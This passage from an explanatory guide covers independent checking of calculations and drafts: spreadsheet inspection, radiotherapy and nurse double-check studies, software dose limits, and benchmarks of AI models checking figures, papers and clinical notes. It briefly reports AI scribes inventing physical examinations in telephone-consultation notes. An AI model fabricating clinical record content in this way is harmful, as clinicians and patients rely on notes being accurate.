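Reading is a poor way to find omissions. Someone who rebuilds the calculation from the original question has to decide what belongs in it, so the two totals may differ if the first version left something out. Panko lists one example, in which Lukasic reproduced two working spreadsheets in a financial modelling language. Both contained errors, in 2.2 and 2.5 per cent of their cells. Two spreadsheets are too few to show that rebuilding works better than reading, but rebuilding is more independent.

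If rebuilding a large spreadsheet would take too long, several people can read it separately and pool what they find. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) recommends limiting an inspection to about two hours and 200 lines of code, because people find fewer errors when they read faster. Long formulas deserve extra time. In Panko's 1999 experiment, inspectors found far fewer of the errors in long formulas than in short ones, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008). Panko also cites a study in which people with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner but found no more errors.

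### Reviews of radiotherapy plans

Before a patient's first radiotherapy session, a medical physicist reviews the treatment plan. The plan is usually already finished, so the review is more like inspecting a spreadsheet than recalculating the answer.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied three years of reports on serious near misses at one institution. In 356 cases, the error arose before the physics review. The researchers judged that the review caught or could have caught 180 of these, about half. Of those 180, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 of the 125, or 38 per cent.

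That detection rate could be too low or too high. A physicist who quietly corrected an error may not have reported it, and errors that nobody ever noticed are missing from the reports. Planted errors avoid both problems. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 kinds of error into six mock patient charts and had eight physicists review them. The physicists caught the errors in 67 per cent of 113 opportunities, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of error:

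- Planned dose different from the prescribed dose: 92 per cent
- Treatment point wrongly placed in the planning software: 38 per cent
- Wrong CT scan used for the plan: 0 per cent

The last figure comes from only a few reviews, and the true rate could be as high as 39 per cent. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a reviewer can compare two doses on the page, but a plan based on the wrong scan may be consistent throughout. To find that mistake, the reviewer has to go back to the list of scans.

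Group review doesn't guarantee a better result. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, slipped faulty treatment plans into the weekly meetings where radiation doctors review each other's cases. Reviewers caught 55 per cent of the plans with clinically significant problems.

Combining different kinds of check seems to work much better than having more people do the same one. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites research by Ford and colleagues in which the physicists' review alone found 63 per cent of errors. Adding other checks, including a doctor's review, a review by the therapists who deliver the treatment, and measurements of the beam itself, raised the figure to 97 per cent. Panko's individual inspectors also found 63 per cent, but three of them together found only 83 per cent. The comparison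 is rough because the two fields differ and the hospital used more than three checks.

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, published September 2026) tested physicists on prostate treatment plans made by AI. A person enters the prescription and the margins, and the software then outlines the organs and plans the treatment automatically. (A margin is a few extra millimetres treated around the target, in case it moves.) The researchers entered wrong values for five of 20 patients. Two had a dose of 66 grays instead of 60. Four had a margin of 3 mm all round instead of the specified 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. One patient had both errors.

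Five physicists reviewed the plans. Four caught the wrong prescription in the first half of the study, and three did so in the second half. (Court and colleagues give the overall rate as 80 per cent, which is slightly higher than those counts imply.) Nobody flagged a correct prescription. The margins went much worse:

- Two physicists did not comment on margins at all and missed every error.
- Three caught every wrong margin but also flagged 37, 69 and 87 per cent of the correct ones.

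Some reviewers recreated the margins in different software, which resembles the independent calculation that Task Group 114 recommends. But two programs can draw slightly different outlines from the same instructions, and the reviewers mistook such differences for errors. Court and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect agreement within 1 mm. That tolerance might have prevented many of the false alarms, and it would still have exposed a 3 mm margin where 6 mm belonged.

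### Double checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, looked for evidence that this reduces errors and found 13 relevant studies. They rated only three as good quality:

- An observational study in a Finnish hospital found fewer errors with double checks.
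- An experiment gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and a wrong dose. When the drug required a double check, 33 per cent of pairs caught the error, compared with 9 per cent when it required a single check. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance, and the two groups also handled different drugs.
- A study in a British children's hospital measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. They followed most steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time.

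None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors.

In a larger 2020 study, Johanna Westbrook and her team observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney (covered in Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors*). Reviewers who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked compared the observations with the patients' records. Except for wrong timing, they counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so the error rates look high.

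| | Double-checked | Not fully double-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy required a double check (3,563 doses) | 72 errors per 100 doses | 71 per 100 |
| Double check was optional (1,577 doses) | 29 per 100 | 37 per 100 |

The required checks made no detectable difference, but they were hardly ever independent. Hospital policy prohibited nurses from sharing details with each other before or during the check, and included a flow chart for following this rule. Only 36 of the 3,563 required checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In more than 92 per cent, one nurse gave the other some of the information to be verified, which researchers call a primed check. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about primed checks but almost none about independent ones.

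Most of the optional checks were primed too, yet errors were less common when nurses chose to do them. A nurse who asks for help because something seems odd may get a more attentive check than one who is following a rule. Another possible explanation is that careful nurses ask for more checks and make fewer errors. The team adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but an observational study can't rule out that explanation.

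In simulations, double checks have missed errors and left out steps. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although the second nurse could have stopped them. In 14 of these, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising it as wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise with planted hazards, participants carried out a median of one of the seven parts of a double check. The most common part was checking the dose, which only 48 per cent did.

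### Whether double checks are worth the time

Safety organisations still recommend double checks, though not for everything. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* accepts that there are few high-quality studies but argues for using independent checks judiciously. ISMP ranks checklists and double checks only fourth among seven kinds of safety measure, according to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*.

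Some figures support double-checking. The same paper cites a trial in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites findings from community pharmacies, where second checks found errors in 2.6 to 4.2 per cent of cases, about half of them potentially significant. The pharmacy figures don't show how many errors the second checkers missed.

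Critics point to the time and money that double-checking takes. In the trial, it prevented about one error for every 1,200 doses. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital and A$2.7 million a year. Double checks also interrupt other work, and they can lead each person to rely on the other, so two signatures on a form don't show that both people thought about the dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse among the reasons that staff skip the checks.

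Some of the disagreement comes from different readings of the same evidence. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking, as nurses do it, is not effective. Koyama and colleagues reported that existing studies generally failed to show a benefit, but they also found few good studies, so a benefit may have gone undetected. Studies are also hard to compare when hospitals use "double check" for different activities. In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) propose a framework for telling these activities apart.

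*Medical error in neonatal units*, a recent survey of 89 Italian newborn units, found that the odds of reporting frequent errors were six times as high in units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs as in units that double-checked every drug. Although this seems to count against selective checks, units with no double check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked every drug. Differences in how willingly units report errors could explain both results.

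The critics have good evidence against requiring a primed check for every dose, since the Sydney hospital spent a great deal on such checks without a measurable benefit. They have much less evidence about independent checks. In Sydney hardly anyone did one, and only three of the 13 studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In the experiment with a simulated patient, nurses caught the planted errors more often when they checked independently. ISMP's case for independent checks rests more on reasoning and small studies than on proof. Westbrook herself advises pharmacists to keep following the existing recommendations on independent checks until there is better research. That seems sensible for an occasional figure with serious consequences, because a few minutes of a colleague's time matters much less than a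 wrong dose or a wrong bid.

### A procedure for an AI-produced figure

The Sydney nurses had clear written instructions to check independently and almost never did so. It is therefore safer to arrange the work so that the second person cannot see the first answer. With a figure from an AI tool, this is easy to do:

1. Write the question without the answer. State the quantity, the unit, whom or what it covers, and whether it is per dose, per day or in total.
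2. Agree on a tolerance. For a drug dose it might be the smallest difference the syringe can measure, and for a budget it might be 2 per cent.
3. Give the second person the question and access to the original records. Hold back the AI tool's answer, its working and any list of inputs it has extracted.
4. Have the second person find the inputs, choose the formula from a reference, and write down the result with its unit. If there is another route to the answer, such as bills instead of floor area, they should take it.
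5. Compare the inputs as well as the results, because two errors can cancel.
6. If the answers agree within the tolerance, record both calculations and use the figure.

If the two answers differ, neither person should assume that the other is wrong. Averaging the answers doesn't help either, because the average of 57 and 67 is 62, and neither calculation gave that figure for the woman's kidney function. Asking the AI tool which answer is correct adds little, since it may repeat its first mistake or just accept the correction.

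The two people should put the calculations side by side and look for the first line where they differ:

- If an input differs, they return to the record it came from. When the record itself looks doubtful, they measure again or ask the person who wrote it.
- If the formula differs, they look it up and confirm that it applies to this case.
- If only the arithmetic differs, they both redo that line.
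- If the inputs and formulas are both defensible, they may be using different conventions. Someone who knows the field has to decide which one the question calls for.

In the kidney example, the two calculations match until the last step, where only the colleague multiplied by 0.85. According to the reference, that factor applies to women, so the answer is 57. If the reference had not settled the question, the doctor should have held back any dose that depended on the figure until a pharmacist or kidney specialist had reviewed it.

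Once they have found the cause, they should check other figures the tool produced in the same way. If it left out the factor for one woman, it may have done so for others.

Someone with no colleague available can still get part of the benefit by hiding the AI tool's answer and redoing the calculation from the original records by another method. Waiting a day may also help. *Sarbanes-Oxley* proposes that people could inspect their own work effectively if they waited a while first, but notes that nobody had tested this for programs or spreadsheets.

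## Using software limits and a second AI model as checkers

A colleague has time to recalculate only a few figures a day, but software can check every entry. The simplest checks are fixed rules about units and ranges. These rules take few resources to run and behave predictably, but they catch only the kinds of error somebody foresaw. An AI model can look for other errors, but it raises false alarms and its misses are harder to predict.

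### Rules about units

A form should reject a number without a unit. It should also offer a short list of units instead of a blank box, because software often misreads units that people type freely. Early versions of Nusrat's grading program for the medical physics test misread properly written answers such as "2.956 mm Al" (millimetres of aluminium).

Once the program has the unit, it can carry it through the calculation. Pint, a free library for the programming language Python, stores each number together with its unit and converts where it can. Three examples show what it does when a program asks for a dose in milligrams:

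- 5 mg/kg × 44 lb: pint converts the pounds and answers 99.8 mg. A program that stored only the numbers would answer 220.
- 0.1 mg/mL × 20 kg: the units do not reduce to milligrams, so pint stops with an error. It would have rejected the "per mL" dose on the Broselow tape in the same way.
- 20 mg/kg/day × 20 kg: the result is 400 mg per day, and pint refuses to treat that as a plain number of milligrams.

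In the last example, if the reference says only "20 mg/kg" and leaves out "per day", pint can't detect that the figure covers a whole day. A programmer can define "dose" as its own unit, so that the software requires either "per day" or "per dose" and keeps the two separate.

Pint also accepts a wrong label, such as 44 kg for a child who weighs 44 pounds. Some different quantities also reduce to the same base units. The gray measures absorbed radiation and the sievert measures its estimated effect on the body, but both are joules per kilogram, so comparing dimensions can't distinguish them. Nusrat's grader, which uses pint, needed an extra rule to do so.

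### Soft and hard limits

Range checks catch some of the errors that unit checks miss. Take the imaginary drug from the hand check, with a usual dose of 4 to 6 mg/kg, and a child of 20 kg. Suppose the software warns outside that range (a soft limit) and blocks anything above 12 mg/kg (a hard limit):

| Entry | Cause | Dose per kg | Software's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | Correct | 5 mg/kg | Accepts it |
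| 220 mg | Someone calculated with pounds | 11 mg/kg | Warns |
| 300 mg | The day's total for three doses, given at once | 15 mg/kg | Blocks it |
| 1,000 mg | Decimal slip | 50 mg/kg | Blocks it |
| 10 mg | Decimal slip the other way | 0.5 mg/kg | Warns, because there is also a lower limit |

The table's limits depend on the weight in the record. If the record wrongly lists the child at 44 kg, the limits rise too, and the software accepts 220 mg without a warning.

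A hard limit prevents only the errors that exceed it. If the hospital raised this one to 60 mg/kg to avoid blocking any legitimate order, the tenfold error would produce only a warning. In Florida, the pharmacy system allegedly issued such a warning and the order went ahead. A hard limit below 1.6 mmol/kg would have stopped it.

A hospital can use its own records to choose where to set a limit. It can test several limits on a year of past orders and count how many legitimate orders each would have blocked. It can then multiply the doses in a sample of those orders by 2.2, 3 and 10, and count how many of these planted errors each limit misses. A limit that blocks two legitimate orders a year and nearly all the tenfold errors is probably worth the two phone calls needed to clear the blocked orders.

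Staff need someone to phone when the software blocks an order. In one arrangement, only a pharmacist can release the order, after asking the prescriber what dose they meant. If staff have no one to phone, they may get around the block on a legitimate order by splitting it into two entries, and the software will then check neither properly.

### How many alarms are real

A soft limit leaves the decision to a person, so its value depends on whether people still read the warnings. That depends largely on what share of the warnings are real. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, only one in twelve was. Suppose 1 per cent of items are again wrong, and a checker has a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent. Out of 10,000 items, it flags 99 of the 100 wrong ones and 1,089 of the 9,900 right ones, so 99 of its 1,188 alarms, or 8 per cent, are real.

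As a formula:

share of alarms that are real = (share wrong × detection rate) ÷ (share wrong × detection rate + share right × false-alarm rate)

The result seems too low for such an accurate checker, but there are 99 times as many right items as wrong ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Changing one number at a time shows which matters most:

| Items that are wrong | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
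|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 11% | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 4% | 20% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% | 11% | 50% |
| 50% | 99% | 11% | 90% |

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, while improving the detection rate barely changes it. The last row shows why a checker can look much better in a trial than at work. Trials often use material in which half the items are wrong, so nine in ten alarms are real.

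At the rates in the first row, a pharmacist who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 11 times out of 12. Dismissing alarms soon becomes a habit, and the real ones look just like the others. If staff dismiss nine alarms in ten unread, they will act on only about 10 of the 99 real ones, so the hospital will correct about 10 per cent of the errors even though the software detects 99 per cent. A less sensitive checker, with 80 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, would raise only 179 alarms. If staff read all of those, they would correct 80 errors.

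With these rates, someone who judged every alarm perfectly would still override 92 per cent of them, so a high override rate does not prove that staff are careless. To find out whether staff are overriding real alarms, the hospital has to have someone who did not handle the orders review a sample of overridden alarms and decide which were real. Sorting the sample by rule also shows which rules to change, and the Tylenol alert in San Francisco would be an obvious candidate.

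A checker can still be acceptable when few of its alarms are real, if the errors are serious and each alarm is quick to settle. At two minutes each, 1,188 alarms take about 40 hours, or 24 minutes for each error found. That time is well spent when checking children's doses, provided the reviewer has 40 hours available.

### Giving an AI model a finished calculation

The rates of 99 and 11 per cent come from a real checker. In the second part of Nusrat's medical physics test, the same twelve models checked a colleague's calculations, half of them correct and half with one planted error. Each model saw every case twice, once with the inputs and a worksheet showing all the steps, and once with the inputs and only the final result. Most models checked 150 wrong and 150 correct calculations in each form, and the two most expensive models checked half as many.

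| Model | With the working: detected / false alarms | Result only: detected / false alarms | Result-only alarms that would be real if 1% of items were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% / 1% | 97% / 0% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% / 0% | 97% / 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% / 1% | 99% / 4% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% / 0% | 97% / 1% | 42% |
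| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% / 2% | 99% / 11% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% / 3% | 95% / 12% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% / 42% | 92% / 36% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% / 5% | 97% / 25% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% / 67% | 90% / 85% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% / 5% | 96% / 39% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% / 61% | 95% / 71% | 1% |

(Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 9 per cent in the last column instead of 8 because Nusrat used unrounded rates.)

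The first five models in the table did very well in both forms, but the two scores of 100 per cent in the last column are uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, yet its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4 per cent. At the unfavourable end of the uncertainty range, only about 28 per cent of its alarms would be real.

The planted errors were also fairly easy to catch, since 85 per cent of them changed the result by at least 5 per cent. The range rule described earlier caught 37 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of correct items. If 1 per cent of items were wrong, 7 per cent of the rule's flags would be real errors, almost the same share as for Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it saw only results. The model would find more than twice as many errors, but a range rule costs almost nothing to run, so it makes sense to put one in place first.

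Hiding the working raised the false-alarm rate of most of the weaker models. A model that sees only a result has to calculate the quantity itself and compare, so when its own calculation is wrong, it flags a correct figure as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised 16 false alarms, and in 11 of them it gave the same wrong value it had reached when Nusrat gave it the problem to solve.

Showing the working has a different drawback, because a model can follow the reasoning and miss a gap in it. GPT-6 Luna missed 11 of 44 omitted factors when it had the worksheet and none when it had only the result. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both accepted two worksheets that used a reference temperature from another protocol, then rejected the same two calculations when they saw only the results.

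Nusrat looked further into this with 20 cases of one omission, the inverse-square correction that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had left out of its own calculations. The faulty worksheets lacked both the correction and the step that computes it. Everything on the page followed correctly from the formulas as written, so a checker had to know that something was missing. Nusrat tested six models:

- Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon caught the omission in all 20 worksheets.
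- GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that left it out.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 17 worksheets, and gpt-oss-120b accepted 18.
- When it saw only results, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of the 20 wrong ones, although it had applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all 20 wrong results and objected to 19 of the 20 correct ones.

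A model that scores well at a calculation may therefore still score poorly at checking it. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the counts show that the failure happens but not how often it would happen with other errors.

The results also suggest a safer arrangement than either form of check, in which a department gives the second model the question without any answer and ordinary software compares the model's answer with the original. In these 20 cases, GPT-6 Luna's own calculations would have exposed at least 17 of the omissions, compared with the 4 it caught by reading worksheets. Claude Opus 5.5's would have exposed all 20. This does not help if the second model makes the same mistake, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did every time, and the second model's own slips would still cause false alarms.

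The request also has to specify which quantity is wanted. In seven of the result-only cases, the colleague's number was correct for a different quantity, such as the monitor units for the whole course instead of one session, and the prompt did not restate which one was wanted. All five of GPT-6.1 Sol's misses on results were among these seven cases.

Evidence on drug orders comes from older models and is less encouraging. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025) used 60 cases of children taking medicines, written by pharmacists and paediatric specialists. Half the cases contained one error in the dose, frequency or choice of drug. In August 2025, GPT-5 caught 27 of the 30 errors but also flagged 8 of the 30 correct cases. Microsoft Copilot caught 29 errors and flagged 7 correct cases. If 1 per cent of orders were wrong, about one in thirty of GPT-5's alarms would be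 real at these rates.

When the tools were given the same cases again two weeks later, Copilot gave responses that matched its earlier ones in 90 per cent of the English cases, and Google's Gemini did so in 70 per cent. Current models would probably do better, but the cases were easier than real orders, because each had complete information and at most one error.

Examples in the prompt can also affect the false-alarm rate. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models found errors in clinical texts. Adding ten randomly chosen examples made the models find more errors but also raise more false alarms. Choosing the ten examples most similar to each text reduced false alarms by about 15 per cent. A pharmacy that wants a model to check children's antibiotics should therefore show it correct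 and incorrect orders for those drugs in children, instead of a general selection.

### Searching a whole paper for errors

A long document is harder to check than one calculation because the model first has to select what to check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The first errors were so simple that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak then made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

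The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about having reported every measure. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A careful human reviewer would probably ask about that.

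Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it found. Some of the other comments may have pointed to real faults in the original papers, and some were probably wrong, but nobody checked. Systems that made more comments generally found more errors, so part of the difference between 71 and 30 may come from how many comments each system made. An AI model also matched comments to planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its results.

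A larger study did look at false alarms. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed second decimal place to percentages that added up to more than 100. Given the same one-sentence request to write a referee's report, three leading models found very different shares of the astrophysics errors:

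| Model | One-sentence request | 978 lines of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% |

Detailed instructions helped the two weaker models a great deal, and helped Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and fetch papers, even more. Its detection rate rose from 29 to 61 per cent. With the short request, it read each paper and replied without running calculations, though it could have run them. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the numbers and found 91 per cent of the numerical errors. Someone who wants a model to recalculate a table should therefore ask it to use code, then check that the code appears in its reply.

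Access to sources helped only when the system had to use them. Some of the planted errors misreported what a cited paper had found. In astrophysics, Claude Code found 27 per cent of these errors. It could download the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, must fetch and read each cited paper before it judges the claim, and it found 47 per cent. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned much of that literature. No model will have learned a firm's internal reports or a patient's records, so in office and hospital work it is safer to attach the source and ask for the passage that supports each figure.

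Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running every system on unaltered copies of the papers and assessing each objection. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the objections were clearly false. This figure is a share of the objections, whereas the false-alarm rate defined earlier is a share of the correct statements in a paper. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30 per cent of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

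These percentages depend on automated judging. AI models assessed most of the objections, and part of Skepthical assessed the mathematical ones, which could have favoured Skepthical in the comparison. A person checked the matching of planted errors for only one paper and checked none of the false alarms. The large differences between models and prompts are unlikely to come from the judging alone, but small differences between systems may.

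### Finding what a note leaves out

The errors that every system missed in the psychology papers were omissions, which are also common in patients' notes written by AI scribes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of scribes' errors. The usual automated check is to give a second model the transcript and the note and ask it to flag problems.

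To test that check, Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had one accurate note and one copy with a single planted error. In 298 copies they removed a fact, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. They tried eight versions of the checking prompt and counted how often the model gave the faulty copy a lower score than the accurate note, with ties counting as half:

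- Added or altered facts: 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, depending on the prompt
- Removed facts: 50 to 63 per cent of pairs, where 50 per cent is a coin toss

In practice a checker sees only one note, which makes omissions harder to find. Telling the model to look for missing information made it flag many complete notes too. With one such prompt, it flagged 42 per cent of the notes with an omission and 32 per cent of the complete ones. Rewording the prompt and asking eight times did not solve the problem.

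Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to examine. An invented allergy is there on the page, and the model can look for it in the transcript. A missing allergy leaves no text to look up. They got better results by turning the task round:

1. One request lists the medically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. The model does not see the note at this stage.
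2. A second request removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades how serious it would be to lose each fact.
3. A third request looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
4. A fixed rule decides from these marks whether to flag the note.

This method flagged 25 per cent of the notes with an omission and 3 per cent of the complete ones, and it named the missing fact. A single long prompt with much the same procedure flagged 37 per cent and 6 per cent respectively, at about a tenth of the cost. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere, for example when the examination findings were gone but the conclusion still referred to them.

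Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an important omission, and these rates hold:

| Method | Omissions found | Omissions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 37 | 113 | 23 |
| Single prompt | 55 | 95 | 53 |

More than half the alarms would be real, so a clinician would have good reason to read them. But most omissions would raise no alarm, and a clinician who assumed that a note without an alarm was complete would mistake most incomplete notes for complete ones. The rates may also differ in other settings. When Fox and colleagues moved to real notes from commercial scribes, the thresholds they had set on the test notes no longer worked, and they had to adjust them.

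One of the checkers in the study is a product the researchers' own company uses. It also did badly on omissions, so the researchers had little to gain from the main finding, but they had a greater stake in the new methods. A doctor reviewed ten notes on which one of these methods disagreed with the best ordinary prompt. The doctor sided with the new method every time without knowing which was which, but was also one of the researchers.

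The list of facts has to come from the transcript rather than the doctor's own note of the consultation. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes with their transcripts and found important discrepancies in every one. The same procedure suits other work. A consultant checking an AI summary of a contract could use one request to list every date, sum and obligation in the contract, and another to look for each item in the summary. For standard documents, a fixed list is better still, because someone can write it once and check it by hand.

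### One model or several

A second model from another developer is usually a better choice than a second run of the same model. Litvak ran the general models on the papers three times, and the repeats turned up no further errors. Combining different models raised the total from 71 to 91, and adding the commercial tools brought it to 93.

A second model is still not fully independent. In Nusrat's test, wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b all matched the result of leaving out the inverse-square correction. The match does not prove that each model made that mistake, but a department using two of these models as calculator and checker could easily have approved the error.

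With two checkers, someone also has to decide whether one alarm is enough. Suppose each has 90 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, they err independently, and 1 per cent of items are wrong:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Alarm if either objects | 99% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Alarm only if both object | 81% | 0.25% | 77% |

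Real models make some of the same mistakes, so both combinations would gain less than this. Which combination to use depends on what an alarm interrupts. A pharmacy could stop an order when both models flag it, and list the orders flagged by only one for a pharmacist to read before the medicine leaves the building. For a report due next week, it is reasonable to read everything either model flagged.

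### What to do with a proposed correction

A model that flags a figure as wrong usually suggests a replacement, and accepting it without checking can do more harm than the original errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 16 correct results, GPT-6 Luna 18 and gpt-oss-120b 37, and every one of these false alarms came with a wrong value. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave a wrong replacement for 23 of the 148 results it was right to flag.

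Suppose a department let Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 10,000 results, 100 of them wrong, and applied every correction automatically. At the rates in Nusrat's test:

- It would correct 83 of the 100 errors and leave 17 results wrong.
- It would replace about 1,089 correct results with wrong ones.

The number of wrong results would rise from 100 to about 1,100. A checking model should therefore be able to comment on a record but not change it. The person who handles the objection should settle it by checking the source, as they would a disagreement between two colleagues.

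A checker sometimes returns no verdict. Mistral Large 3 gave no usable answer on 23 of its 300 result checks. Software that looks only for the word "incorrect" would let those 23 through. The software should release a figure only when the checker has explicitly accepted it and send everything else to a person.

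## Reviewing an AI draft without being led by it

When a checking model flags a figure, a person has to read the draft and decide whether the figure is wrong. Many professionals also spend part of the day approving AI-written text, such as consultation notes or replies to patients. They know the field and can look things up, but reading a finished draft makes some errors harder to notice.

Suppose a patient asks her doctor whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. An AI tool drafts a reply telling her to take 400 mg up to three times a day with food. That is an ordinary adult dose, so the doctor may check the draft sentence by sentence and find nothing wrong. But the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. If the doctor had written the reply from scratch, he would probably have looked at her list of medicines first.

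### How a fluent draft changes the task

The draft gives the doctor an answer before he has formed his own, and his later thinking tends to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The draft also leaves out the warfarin, and nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Instead of asking what to tell the patient, which would require him to look for facts, the doctor now asks whether the reply seems fit to send, which he can decide just by reading it.

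As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, automation bias can therefore lead people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the tool did not mention. The doctor who sends the ibuprofen reply makes both errors.

Good writing makes a draft more convincing without making it more accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a small study in which health professionals rated replies by GPT-3.5 and by doctors. The AI's replies scored higher for empathy and readability but did not differ significantly in accuracy.

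A document that looks complete can also contain invented details. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes and found that two had written physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. Doctors expect an examination section in a note, so its presence probably reassures them. Anyone who asked how the doctor had examined a patient by phone would have found the error. Of the 565 notes audited, 31 per cent had at least one confirmed failure, and the largest group of failures involved missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines.

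Reviewers often have little time for such questions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misgrade.

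The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce mental effort, but clinicians get that benefit only if they put less effort into the work, which can mean reviewing the output less carefully. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research that found people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure alone as mixed.

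### A trial with errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan provides the clearest evidence that wrong AI advice misleads trained readers. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the trial's plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references.

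One group of 22 received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. The other 22 received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
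|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
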